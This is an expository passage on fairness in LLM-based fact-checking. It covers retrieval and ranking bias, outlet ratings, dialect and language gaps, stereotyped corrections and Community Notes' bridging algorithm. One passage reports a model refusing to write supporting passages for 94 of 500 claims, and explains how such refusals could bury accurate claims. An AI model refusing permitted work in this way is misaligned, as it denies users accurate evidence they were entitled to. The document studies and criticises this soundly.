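A corrector can apply the same standard of proof to both parties and still treat them unequally if the documents it reads come mostly from one side. Readers have little chance of noticing, because they see the verdict and perhaps a few links, but not the documents the system left out or never found.

### From a claim to a few passages

Most current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents and gives them to an LLM along with the question, so the model doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training.

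The system starts by turning the claim into a search query. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite each claim as a yes-or-no question, then entered the question into Google. Other systems break the claim into parts. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) let an LLM choose what to look up, read a summary of the results and search again until it was ready to give a verdict. The search tool received only the queries, not the original claim.

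The search returns candidates, such as the ten web pages Ge and colleagues kept for each question. Software cuts these pages into passages and scores each one for relevance. Some methods count the words a passage shares with the query. Others convert both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how close the two lists are. The system then ranks the passages and gives the top few to the LLM. Ge and colleagues used the top five in their main tests.

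The choice of search service alone can change the evidence a model receives. To check a claim about oil prices, the agent built by Tian and colleagues looked up the price in June 2008. One service reported a peak of $126.33 a barrel and a price of $132.32 for Brent crude. The other added that oil had settled above $140 on 27 June. A claim that oil passed $140 that month would look wrong if the agent saw only the first service's results.

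Relevance scores also measure whether a passage is about the claim, not whether the passage is true, so a page that repeats a rumour word for word may score higher than a careful denial. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) cites two benchmarks. Retrieval systems favoured supporting documents on one, at about 58.5%, and covered every perspective in only 40% of cases on the other.

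### How ranking magnifies small differences

People who use a search engine look mostly at the first results. Researchers often estimate the attention that a result receives at rank $j$ with a discount that *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives as

$$v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(j+1)}.$$

The first result has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.50. The next three have 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36.

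Suppose a search finds three documents that support a claim, each with a relevance score of 0.81, and three that refute it, each with a score of 0.80. The supporting documents take the first three places and get a total attention weight of 2.13, while the refuting documents get 1.17. A difference of about 1% in relevance scores therefore gives the supporting documents about 1.8 times as much attention.

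The gap grows when the system passes on only some of the documents.

| Documents passed on | Weight of supporting documents | Weight of refuting documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.13 | 1.17 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 0.82 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 0.43 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0 | Only one side remains |

This discount describes human readers, and an LLM may distribute its attention differently. But even a model that attended equally to every passage would receive nothing from the refuting side if the system passed on only three documents. Short lists are common in practice. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing returned an average of 10.3 on their first page.

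Passing more documents to the model can help, but doesn't always. Tian and colleagues found that more sources improved their system. Ge and colleagues found no gain from going from five passages to ten, and with one prompting method, one model's accuracy fell from 72% to 57%. They attribute this to less relevant passages and the models' difficulty with long inputs. Both teams used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones handle long inputs better, so an operator would have to repeat the test on its own system.

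Another remedy, tested by Kim and Diaz (2024) in *Towards Fair RAG*, is to replace the fixed ranking with a random one in which a higher score gives a document a better chance of ranking near the top. Over many requests, documents with nearly equal scores then receive nearly equal exposure. In tests of twelve systems on seven tasks, this usually did little harm to answer quality and sometimes improved it.

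The method suits a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times better than it suits a label that a platform attaches once. If the system draws three of the six documents at random with equal chances, all three come from the same side in 2 of the 20 possible draws, so one answer in ten would rest on one side's evidence alone. Both sides would get about equal exposure across all the chatbot's users, but the author of a labelled post would have no later draws to offset a one-sided one.

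### What a fair ranking could mean

Researchers who study rankings do not agree on a definition of fairness. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that some definitions take account of each candidate's merit and others deliberately leave it out. For a corrector, there are at least three possible aims:

- Equal exposure gives each side of a dispute the same share of attention.
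- Exposure in proportion to evidential quality gives a document twice the attention if its evidence is twice as good. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) states the general rule, that each document's exposure should be proportional to its merit $M_i$. If the scores of 0.81 and 0.80 measured merit, the two sides should receive almost identical attention.
- Fair credibility gives each source the belief that its knowledge of the matter deserves. This is what the four-party framework calls epistemic justice.

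These aims diverge when a vocal minority disputes a scientific consensus. For example, someone might post that vaccines cause autism, and a search might find four large studies that found no link and six blog posts that repeat the result of one small study. An operator might rate the quality of each large study at 9 and each blog post at 1.

| Rule | Exposure for the studies | Exposure for the blog posts |
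|---|---|---|
| Every document counts equally | 40% | 60% |
| Each side counts equally | 50% | 50% |
| Exposure in proportion to quality | 86% | 14% |
| The same, with the six posts treated as one source | 97% | 3% |

Giving each side equal exposure produces false balance here. Counting documents equally is worse, because it rewards whoever publishes most. Ranking by quality is much better, but it still gives the bloggers credit for repetition. Fair credibility removes that credit, since six people who copied the same study are not six independent sources. It also requires the system to consider what each source is in a position to know. A parent who writes that a child fell ill a week after a vaccination deserves to be believed about the illness and the date, but the account cannot establish the cause.

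Take the claim that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, and suppose that four competent studies found losses, three found none, and economists dispute the methods of all seven. Quality scores help less here, because choosing them means taking a side in that dispute. Equal exposure is easier to defend, since neither camp can crowd out the other by publishing more. But sorting the studies into two camps could hide the most useful finding, for example that the losses appear only after large increases. A fair ranking would also include an employers' federation and a trade union for what they know about hiring and pay, but wouldn't treat either as neutral, because both have an interest in the answer.

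Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested a form of equal exposure on 210 controversial questions. They first added accurate documents that argued for only one side. When these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models tested shifted towards that side. Checking each document for errors would not have prevented this, because the facts were correct.

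Yang and colleagues' defence sorts the retrieved documents by stance and gives the model a fixed quota of two in favour, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. They scored each answer as +1, 0 or −1 and averaged the scores. The full method moved the average closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350. An average near zero does not mean that each answer was balanced, because a system that argued strongly for one side on half the questions and against it on the other half would also score zero.

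Yang and colleagues intend the quota only for questions with no widely accepted answer. If applied to the vaccine claim, it would guarantee the bloggers two of the five places. The operator therefore has to decide whether a question is open before knowing what the evidence shows, and that decision determines much of the verdict. It would be safer to retrieve by quality first and balance the sides only if good evidence conflicts.

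Agrawal and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of question mathematically. Let $\theta$ be what the user wants to know and $\mathcal{D}$ the documents. For a factual question, more evidence should concentrate belief on the one true value $\theta^*$. For a question about opinion, it should reproduce the spread of views in the population:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \to \delta(\theta - \theta^*) \quad \text{(fact)}, \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \to P_{\text{pop}}(\theta) \quad \text{(opinion)}.$$

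Correctors mostly check facts, but some of those facts are about people's opinions. To check a post that "small businesses hate the new tax", a system needs a representative sample of owners' views, and the most authoritative single document would be a poor substitute. Making the sample more balanced in one respect can make it less balanced in another. When Agrawal and colleagues made retrieval from an online sellers' forum cover a wider range of sentiment, the share of business-size categories covered by the documents fell from 78% to 68%.

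### When the query takes a side

A system's own queries can favour one verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured the size of this effect in HerO, an open fact-checking system. HerO first has an LLM write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim, then looks for real documents that resemble them. The imaginary articles therefore influence which documents HerO finds, though they are never used as evidence themselves.

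Bakke and Heggelund ran 500 claims through the system, instructing the model to write passages that supported the claim in one version, refuted it in another and presented both sides in a third. Of the documents retrieved by the supporting or refuting version, only 42% were retrieved by both.

The verdicts changed much less. The ordinary system labelled 66.8% of the claims refuted and 28.4% supported. With supporting passages, the refuted share fell by four percentage points and the supported share rose by four. Refuting or balanced passages changed no category's share by more than 0.8 points. These are net changes, so individual verdicts that changed in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The system's overall score on the benchmark also dropped, from 0.518 to 0.48 with supporting passages and 0.49 with refuting ones.

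In one of their examples, the shift affected the verdict on an accusation against a single person. A post claimed that the US politician Matt Gaetz had been part of a company that paid $75 million over hospice fraud. The correct verdict was "refuted", because the company had been sold in 2004 and the lawsuit came in 2013. The refuting and balanced versions reached that verdict, but the supporting version returned "conflicting evidence" and the ordinary one "not enough evidence".

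It is reassuring that most verdicts were stable, but this may depend on the collection. HerO searched a fixed set of material supplied with the benchmark's claims, so different documents could easily have contained the same information. When Yang and colleagues changed the collection itself, the answers changed too. *Towards FairRAG* (2026), a study of how often demographic groups appear in generated text, likewise found that balance in the output closely followed balance in retrieval. A biased query probably does limited damage where good evidence is plentiful, and more where the system has little to choose from.

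Bakke and Heggelund also found an unplanned imbalance. The model refused to write at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused to write a refuting passage for only two. Most of the claims in the collection were false, so these refusals may have done little harm there. Refusals are more dangerous when a claim sounds harmful but is accurate. If someone correctly posted that a manufacturer had recalled a contaminated batch of vaccine, a model that refused to write the supporting passage would make the recall notice harder to find. An operator could guard against this by recording each refusal and then searching with the words of the claim itself.

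The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, and its designers' choices about what it should refuse do not carry over to other models. The test is more useful as a method than for its results, since an operator can run it on any system that writes its own queries.

The user's phrasing may also affect the search, though the evidence is weak. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, gave four chatbots the same claims, worded either as a fact-checker would put them or as someone who believed them would. Low-credibility sites made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's citations with the fact-checker's wording and 2.7% with the believer's, but the margins of error overlapped.

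### Ratings of news outlets

A system can use outside ratings to prevent unreliable pages from outranking reliable ones. A common choice is Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets for political leaning and factual accuracy. Such ratings can settle simple conflicts between sources. For example, when Ge and colleagues looked up the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over President Macron's remarks on Islamist terrorism, the BBC contradicted Iran's Mehr News Agency, which MBFC rates as untrustworthy.

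Ge and colleagues collected 611 claims on which retrieved pages disagreed and tried three ways of using MBFC's ratings. The first dropped passages from low-rated outlets, the second added the rating to each passage's relevance score, and the third left the ranking unchanged but gave the model a description of the outlet alongside each passage. The table shows macro F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100, for two models that answered directly.

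| Use of ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Drop low-rated outlets | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add the rating to the relevance score | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe each outlet to the model | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Changing the ranking made both models worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a well-regarded outlet may say little about the claim, and that a single number leaves out most of the information in a description. Describing the outlets improved results by only about two points. Simple accuracy would have hidden these differences, because the right answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims.

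An outlet's rating is also a weak guide to the reliability of any particular article. MBFC had flagged only 30% of the sources that misled on these claims as unreliable, so a filter based on its ratings would have let the other 70% through.

Whoever uses the ratings also adopts the raters' judgements. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Wikipedia accounted for nearly a third of all citations to sites that MBFC had rated. MBFC rated Wikipedia's credibility at −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. An operator that dropped every source below the midpoint would lose the site AI search engines cite most, and few of its users would know why.

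The raters also decide where the political centre lies. Zhang and colleagues found that the sites cited by all the search engines they tested, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average by MBFC's scale. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, also used MBFC's ratings. Across 24,000 Google queries, they found that the AI answers cited fewer left-leaning sources, and more right-leaning and centrist ones, than the ordinary results did. Both findings can be true, because Google's AI answers could lean left of MBFC's centre but less far left than its ordinary results. A critic can therefore accuse AI search of favouring either side by choosing which baseline to mention.

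### When a model judges the source

MBFC rates about 8,000 sites, so a system that relies on it will often encounter unrated sources. Ge and colleagues tried filling the gaps with LLM-written descriptions and found no clear benefit.

An LLM's own ratings of news outlets can be unfair. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models from 2024 the homepages of 2,302 news sites and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They were less accurate with sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini marked 33% of these as unreliable. All three models made this mistake substantially more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones.

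The result depends on accepting NewsGuard's ratings, and someone who thinks NewsGuard is too generous to right-leaning sites could read it as a correction. But the models had little basis for disagreeing with NewsGuard, because they saw only a homepage, while NewsGuard's staff also examine matters such as how an outlet corrects its errors. The words the models picked out from sites they called unreliable included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state". An outlet suffers epistemic injustice if it loses credibility because of the subjects it covers rather than its record. This also harms its readers, because the system discounts accurate reporting from a source they trust.

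Outlets can also gain credibility they have not earned. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 often gave "local news" as a reason for judging a site reliable. That is usually sensible, but anyone can make a website look like a local newspaper.

### Partisan sites posing as local news

Political groups made partisan news websites before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard's analysts tested how often chatbots cited these sites and published the results in POLITICO on 25 September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer labelled a site it cited as partisan.

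ChatGPT cited the partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four percentage points, and the order in the middle of the list means little. The prompts also involved topics that those sites had covered, so the 48.2% figure does not describe election questions in general.

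Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which could explain the gap even if the chatbots had no preference for the left. A system that treats every page alike gives more exposure to whoever pays for more pages. Giving each side equal exposure would be a poor remedy, since readers would get equal amounts of undisclosed political advertising from both. Telling readers who runs each site would help them more, and the system could still use any accurate information on it.

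NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But separate reporting supports the main point. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes a network of 37 sites whose operators NPR could not identify. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

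Huo also reported that Google's products avoided promoting these sites, so a tool can search the open web without citing them. A simple check for whether every article on a site promotes one candidate would have caught the Beacon and would apply equally to both parties.

### Evidence that the system cannot reach

Every rule for fair ranking applies only to the documents that the search has found. A system can therefore score perfectly on exposure and still be unfair to people whose evidence the search missed.

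Some documents are missing because website owners keep bots out, either by publishing a file that asks them not to visit certain pages or by blocking them outright. Owners may do this to protect paid articles or to prevent heavy traffic from slowing the site. But if Sonoma County's website had blocked bots in September 2020 and Gateway Pundit's had not, an automated corrector would have found the accusation and missed the denial, and the county would have seemed to have no answer.

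An operator can reduce this risk by recording when its system fails to open a page. Failing to open a county's statement justifies a pause or a human check, whereas the absence of any statement is slight evidence for the rumour. The operator could also ask election offices and health agencies to supply their statements directly. This would resemble the curated evidence that greatly improved verdicts in the tests by DeVerna and colleagues, but it would favour institutions with the staff to take part.

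Other evidence is missing because nobody has published it, or because it is published only in a language that the system searches badly. Vykopal and colleagues tested four chatbots on 100 claims about five topics. For three of the four, the share of citations to credible sites was lowest on local claims. Perplexity's share was 79% on local claims and 92% on climate change, and Qwen Chat's was 66% on local claims and 90% on health. Each topic had only 20 claims. The researchers also left out sites that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had not rated, so part of the gap may reflect which countries' newspapers MBFC covers rather than how good they are.

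Thin coverage also makes manipulation easier. If a system selects five documents and only two honest ones exist, three relevant pages of propaganda would form a majority, whereas with a hundred honest documents those pages would have to outrank nearly all of them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media and tailor their pages to search engines. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations to disinformation sites in chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Even so, low-credibility sites made up at most 4.6% of any chatbot's citations on that topic.

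A cautious system would answer "not enough evidence" more often where coverage is thin. That protects authors from verdicts based on two or three weak pages, but it leaves more rumours uncorrected for speakers of small languages. An operator that wants to serve these speakers equally has to spend more on each of their claims, for example by paying local reporters or fact-checkers to gather evidence that a search cannot find.

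## Stereotypes and the treatment of social groups

Thin evidence is only one reason why a corrector may serve some groups worse than others. Imagine a city where people are arguing online about burglaries, and some of them blame the Torvans, an invented ethnic minority. The corrector can wrong Torvans in three ways:

- It labels an accurate post by a Torvan false because of the way the author writes.
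- It misses a false rumour about Torvan burglars, or a message in the Torvan language that gives the wrong polling day.
- It correctly rejects the rumour, but in words that repeat or imply the stereotype behind it.

An accurate post labelled as misinformation is a false positive and a missed rumour is a false negative, so an operator can count both. Error rates would not reveal a stereotyped correction if the verdict it accompanies is correct, as it can be. The harms can also overlap. Neumann and colleagues point out that a wrong label on someone's post about their own community harms them both as its author and as a member of the group it describes.

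### What hate-speech detection revealed

The best-known evidence comes from software that detects hate speech and abuse rather than falsehood. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that widely used training datasets linked features of African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary, to labels for toxic speech. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found bias in the same direction in all of them.

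Part of the problem came from the annotators who labeled the training examples. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were less likely to call it offensive. In a 2022 study by Sap's team, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on labels from an unrepresentative panel can therefore flag a group's ordinary speech and miss attacks on the same group.

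Classifiers can also mistake identity words for signs of toxicity when those words appear disproportionately in abusive training examples, as Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018. If most training posts that contain "gay" are insults, the classifier may learn to flag the word, even in "I am gay". Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) found in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* that LLMs' toxicity judgements still shift with dialect, although their disagreement with human judges was the more persistent problem.

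These results are only an analogy for misinformation systems. Who says a sentence and how they say it affect whether it is insulting, but not whether it gives the correct closing time for a polling station. A corrector that compares a claim with retrieved documents also has less reason to rely on style than one that judges the text alone. However, a text-only classifier could easily learn to treat nonstandard grammar as a sign of falsehood if its accurate training examples came mostly from newspapers and its false ones from social media.

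### When the speaker changes and the claim does not

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested disinformation detectors on existing true and false texts that software had converted into 50 English dialects using grammar rules. "Cold weather causes the flu", for example, became "cold weather gi yuh flu" in Jamaican Creole, which is just as false. The detectors' F1 scores fell by 1.4–3.6% on dialect versions of human-written texts, and some models lost more than 33% on mixed content. Because F1 combines true texts wrongly flagged with falsehoods missed, these figures do not show which kind of error increased. Real speakers may also write differently from the software.

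LLMs also answer factual questions less accurately when the questions are worded in nonstandard English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions they had answered correctly in standard English. When the questions were worded in African American or Singaporean English, accuracy fell by 5–16 percentage points on one benchmark and 7–20 on another. Choosing only questions the model got right exaggerates the loss, because any changed answer counts as an error. But average accuracy also fell across the full set.

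Dialect can also affect the traits a model associates with a writer. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models associated dialect with traits such as carelessness more strongly than they did standard German with artificial errors, so the bias was not just a reaction to unusual spelling. A corrector that used eyewitness posts as evidence could therefore give a dialect speaker's testimony less weight, which would be an epistemic injustice.

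In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) asked six LLMs to judge 8,243 statements from PolitiFact and changed only the gender of the speaker's job title, for example from "assemblyman" to "assemblywoman". Depending on the model, 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts changed between the male and female versions.

Those figures probably overstate the effect of gender, because some verdicts would change even if the title stayed the same, and the researchers did not report how often this happened. If a model had a 10% chance of answering "false" to a statement, two runs with identical wording would give different verdicts 18% of the time. The net shift in verdicts is better evidence, since random changes should roughly cancel out. Three models called statements false more often when the speaker was a man, by 2.2 or 2.3 percentage points (roughly 180 to 190 statements). Two others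 did so more often when the speaker was a woman, by less than one point, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant difference.

An operator can remove much of this risk by hiding the author's details from the step that judges the claim, except when the claim is about the author. For example, the system cannot check "I was censored for a year" without knowing who wrote it. Hiding dialect is harder because the claim is written in it. The system could restate each claim in standard wording before checking it, but it would then need a way to catch mistakes in the restatement.

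### Verdicts by language and region

To isolate the effect of language, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, tested eight openly available models without web search on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages.

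The gap was 0.006 to 0.014 for the three largest models, but 0.116 and 0.130 for the two smallest, one of which scored 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. But even one of the largest models, from DeepSeek, scored 0.875 in English and 0.642 in Arabic, so a small average gap can hide a large gap between two languages. The test covered only widely used languages. *BLUFF* (Lucas, 2026) reports that falsehood detectors lost up to 25.3% of their F1 score in languages with little training data.

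The accuracy of LLM fact-checking also depends on where a claim comes from. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested models from 2024 on 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions. They counted North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for two of the models.

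| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, North | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, South | Llama 3.3, North | Llama 3.3, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 92.0% | 77.7% | 89.0% | 75.3% |
| Wikipedia | 63.0% | 34.0% | 88.3% | 72.0% |
| The article that settled the claim | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% |

When given the right article, the models did almost equally well for every region, which suggests that the gap came mainly from missing knowledge. Access to Wikipedia widened the gap. But Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as wrong, and Claude gave that answer to 285 of the 600 statements when it could use Wikipedia. It called only seven of the 300 true statements false. In this test, people in the Global South would therefore have suffered more from missing verdicts than from having true statements called false.

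Supplying the right article is also harder for some regions. Neumann and colleagues (2022) reported about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America, 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia. Even when a fact-check exists, software may fail to find it. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that most models were worse at matching claims to earlier fact-checks when the input was not in English.

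Misleading evidence widens the gap in fact-checking accuracy between languages. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave models good evidence on 190 claims and then tampered with it. Misleading edits cut one small model's accuracy in English from 80% to 17%, and the losses were larger in languages with less training data. Translating Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap between languages.

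A policy report from the MULTIDISIN project describes minority-language speakers as targets of identity-based disinformation whose languages also get the least moderation and fact-checking. They may therefore be the easiest people to mislead with false claims about themselves. According to FuJo's *New report exposes language gap in Europe's fight against disinformation* (2026), the report draws on webinars, an expert workshop and a literature review, so it is better evidence that specialists see a common pattern than of how large the gap in moderation and fact-checking is.

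### Asking a model to speak for a group

An operator could have an LLM rate each claim's potential harm from the viewpoints of different groups, to avoid overlooking rumours that harm a minority. Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Diverse, but Divisive*. They asked the model to answer as a man or as a woman and rate how likely each of 160 claims was to harm some demographic groups more than others. They then compared its ratings with those of 27 American crowd workers.

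The model exaggerated the difference between men's and women's ratings. With one prompt, the exaggeration was statistically significant in nine of ten categories, including weather and entertainment. It was greater for health and science than for abortion, and it appeared even in a category of control statements such as "A circle is round". Another prompt, which mentioned gender once instead of twice, produced smaller exaggerations in most categories. An organisation that used the model's ratings to identify women's particular concerns could spend its time on differences that hardly exist.

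When the prompt did not mention gender, the model's ratings were about equally close to women's and men's on most topics. On abortion they were closer to men's, with an average squared distance of 0.86 from men's ratings and 2.16 from women's. False claims about abortion are most likely to harm women, so a system that relied on these ratings might give such claims the wrong priority.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and with only 27 raters, a few women with strong views could account for much of the abortion result. But Feroz and Kunst's newer models were also poor substitutes for human readers. The slower alternative is to ask people from the groups concerned. Gemelli, Caselli and Zanchi (2026) did this in *Beyond Fake News Detection*, working with contributors from different communities to build a collection of news articles in English, Farsi, Italian and Russian.

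### Two corrections of a false crime statistic

Suppose someone posts that half of the people convicted of burglary in the city last year were Torvan. Court records list 90 convictions, six of them of Torvans. That is 7%, the same as the Torvan share of the population. An LLM might write:

> Torvans do not commit half of the city's burglaries. Court records link them to only 6 of last year's 90 convictions. Most Torvans are law-abiding.

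The verdict and the numbers are right, but the correction opens with the accusation and turns a claim about convictions into a broader one about who commits burglary. "Torvan burglars" treats ethnicity as a type of criminal. "Most Torvans are law-abiding" sounds kind, yet few people would write it about the city's majority, and it suggests that a sizeable minority of Torvans are not. Without the population share, readers also cannot tell that six convictions out of 90 is unremarkable. A better correction reads:

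> Courts convicted 90 people of burglary in the city last year. Six of them, or 7%, were Torvan, which matches the Torvan share of the population. The post's figure of one half is wrong.

This version still names the group, because readers need to know which claim is wrong. It gives the record first and mentions the false figure once. Repeating a claim tends to make it seem truer, although in most experiments on corrections, one clear repetition did little harm. The greater risk may be that readers stop believing the false figure but still associate Torvans with burglary. An operator would miss this if it tested its corrections only by asking whether people still believe the figure.

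Evidence about stereotypes in LLM-written corrections is thin, and the closest results concern ordinary chatbot replies. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten varieties of English evaluate replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The speakers rated replies to nonstandard varieties 19% worse for stereotyping and 15% worse for condescension than replies to standard ones. Chatbots that fact-check claims for users may have the same problem, but the study did not measure how often corrections stereotype the people a claim is about.

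A corrector must not hide unwelcome facts to avoid stereotypes. If 12 of the 90 people convicted had been Torvan, the post would still be wrong, but an honest correction would say that 13% were Torvan, almost twice the group's share of the population. It could add an explanation, such as a difference in age or policing, only if there were evidence for one.

A corrector must also accept accurate claims about group differences. Sickle-cell disease is more common among people with African ancestry, and a model that treated every generalisation about ethnicity as prejudice might put a warning on useful health advice. *DART* (2026) offers some evidence that training can improve both equal treatment and the handling of group differences. A small Llama model's accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. In a separate set of 280 realistic queries, the share of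 replies that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.

### Do adjustments for groups break neutrality?

A critic can object that an operator abandons procedural neutrality when it retrains a system for one dialect, adds a correction for one language or spends more to check one community's claims. The objection is serious because an operator could make exceptions for groups it favours and describe them all as fairness.

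Running the same software on every post does not necessarily apply the same standard to each one. A court can provide an interpreter for one witness without lowering the standard of proof. If a model's verdicts on Arabic posts are guesses, Arabic claims are not being held to the standard applied in English, and fixing the model brings the treatment of the two languages closer together.

Some repairs do little or no harm to other groups. Ahmad and colleagues found that their models often represented the truth of a claim internally but failed to express it outside English. They adjusted the models' internal activations separately for each language, which closed 75% of the gap on average and left the English results unchanged. In hate-speech detection, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to ignore signs of African American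 English. It wrongly flagged far fewer posts in that dialect, with minimal effect on its overall performance.

Separate confidence thresholds for different groups are harder to defend, but they can be neutral too. Suppose claims that a system scores at 0.9 for falsehood are false 95% of the time in English but only 80% of the time in Greek. With a single threshold of 0.9, the system would label Greek speakers' posts on weaker evidence. Setting a higher threshold for Greek, so that a label requires the same 95% probability in both languages, would apply one standard to everyone. Choosing thresholds that give each group the same number of labels would abandon that single standard and raise the conflict between fairness measures that also affects political parties.

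Sabadin and colleagues warn that raising a system's cut-off for flagging posts, to protect a dialect's speakers from wrong labels, also leaves them less protected from harmful posts. Their tests of five moderation systems in eleven languages also show why an operator should report both false positives and false negatives for each group. A system that recognises almost nothing in a language also flags almost nothing, so if the report covers only false positives, the language the system handles worst can look the most fairly treated.

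Measuring these errors requires knowing who belongs to which group. A post usually shows the user's language but often not their gender or ethnicity, and Neumann and colleagues caution that software that guesses gender can harm transgender people. An operator could instead recruit volunteers who describe themselves and agree to have their posts tested. The sample would be smaller and less representative, but the operator would not have to infer every user's identity to treat them fairly.

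## Agreement across political camps as a test of fairness

An operator that doubts its own judgement of fairness can, like Community Notes, require approval from raters who usually disagree with one another. The reasoning is that a slanted note will please one camp and annoy the other, so approval from both suggests that the note is fair. The operator then needs no definition of neutrality or list of trusted sources. But the rule works only if raters judge independently, and it keeps a correction hidden when one camp refuses to accept it, however good the evidence.

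### From majority vote to bridging

Community Notes originally gave a note helpful status if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) explains that a large enough group on one side could decide the outcome, because contributors tended to approve notes by like-minded authors and reject notes by opponents. On 28 February 2022, the platform switched to a bridging algorithm, which estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and identifies approval that the rater's viewpoint does not explain.

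The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's, $f_n$, which raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm finds the viewpoints that best fit the ratings, without any labels for left or right. These viewpoints match political leaning closely, although Bertani and colleagues caution that they can also reflect other disagreements.

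The fitting method penalises large values, so a few ratings cannot easily produce an extreme score. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the method attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoints. Only the remaining approval counts towards a note's helpfulness.

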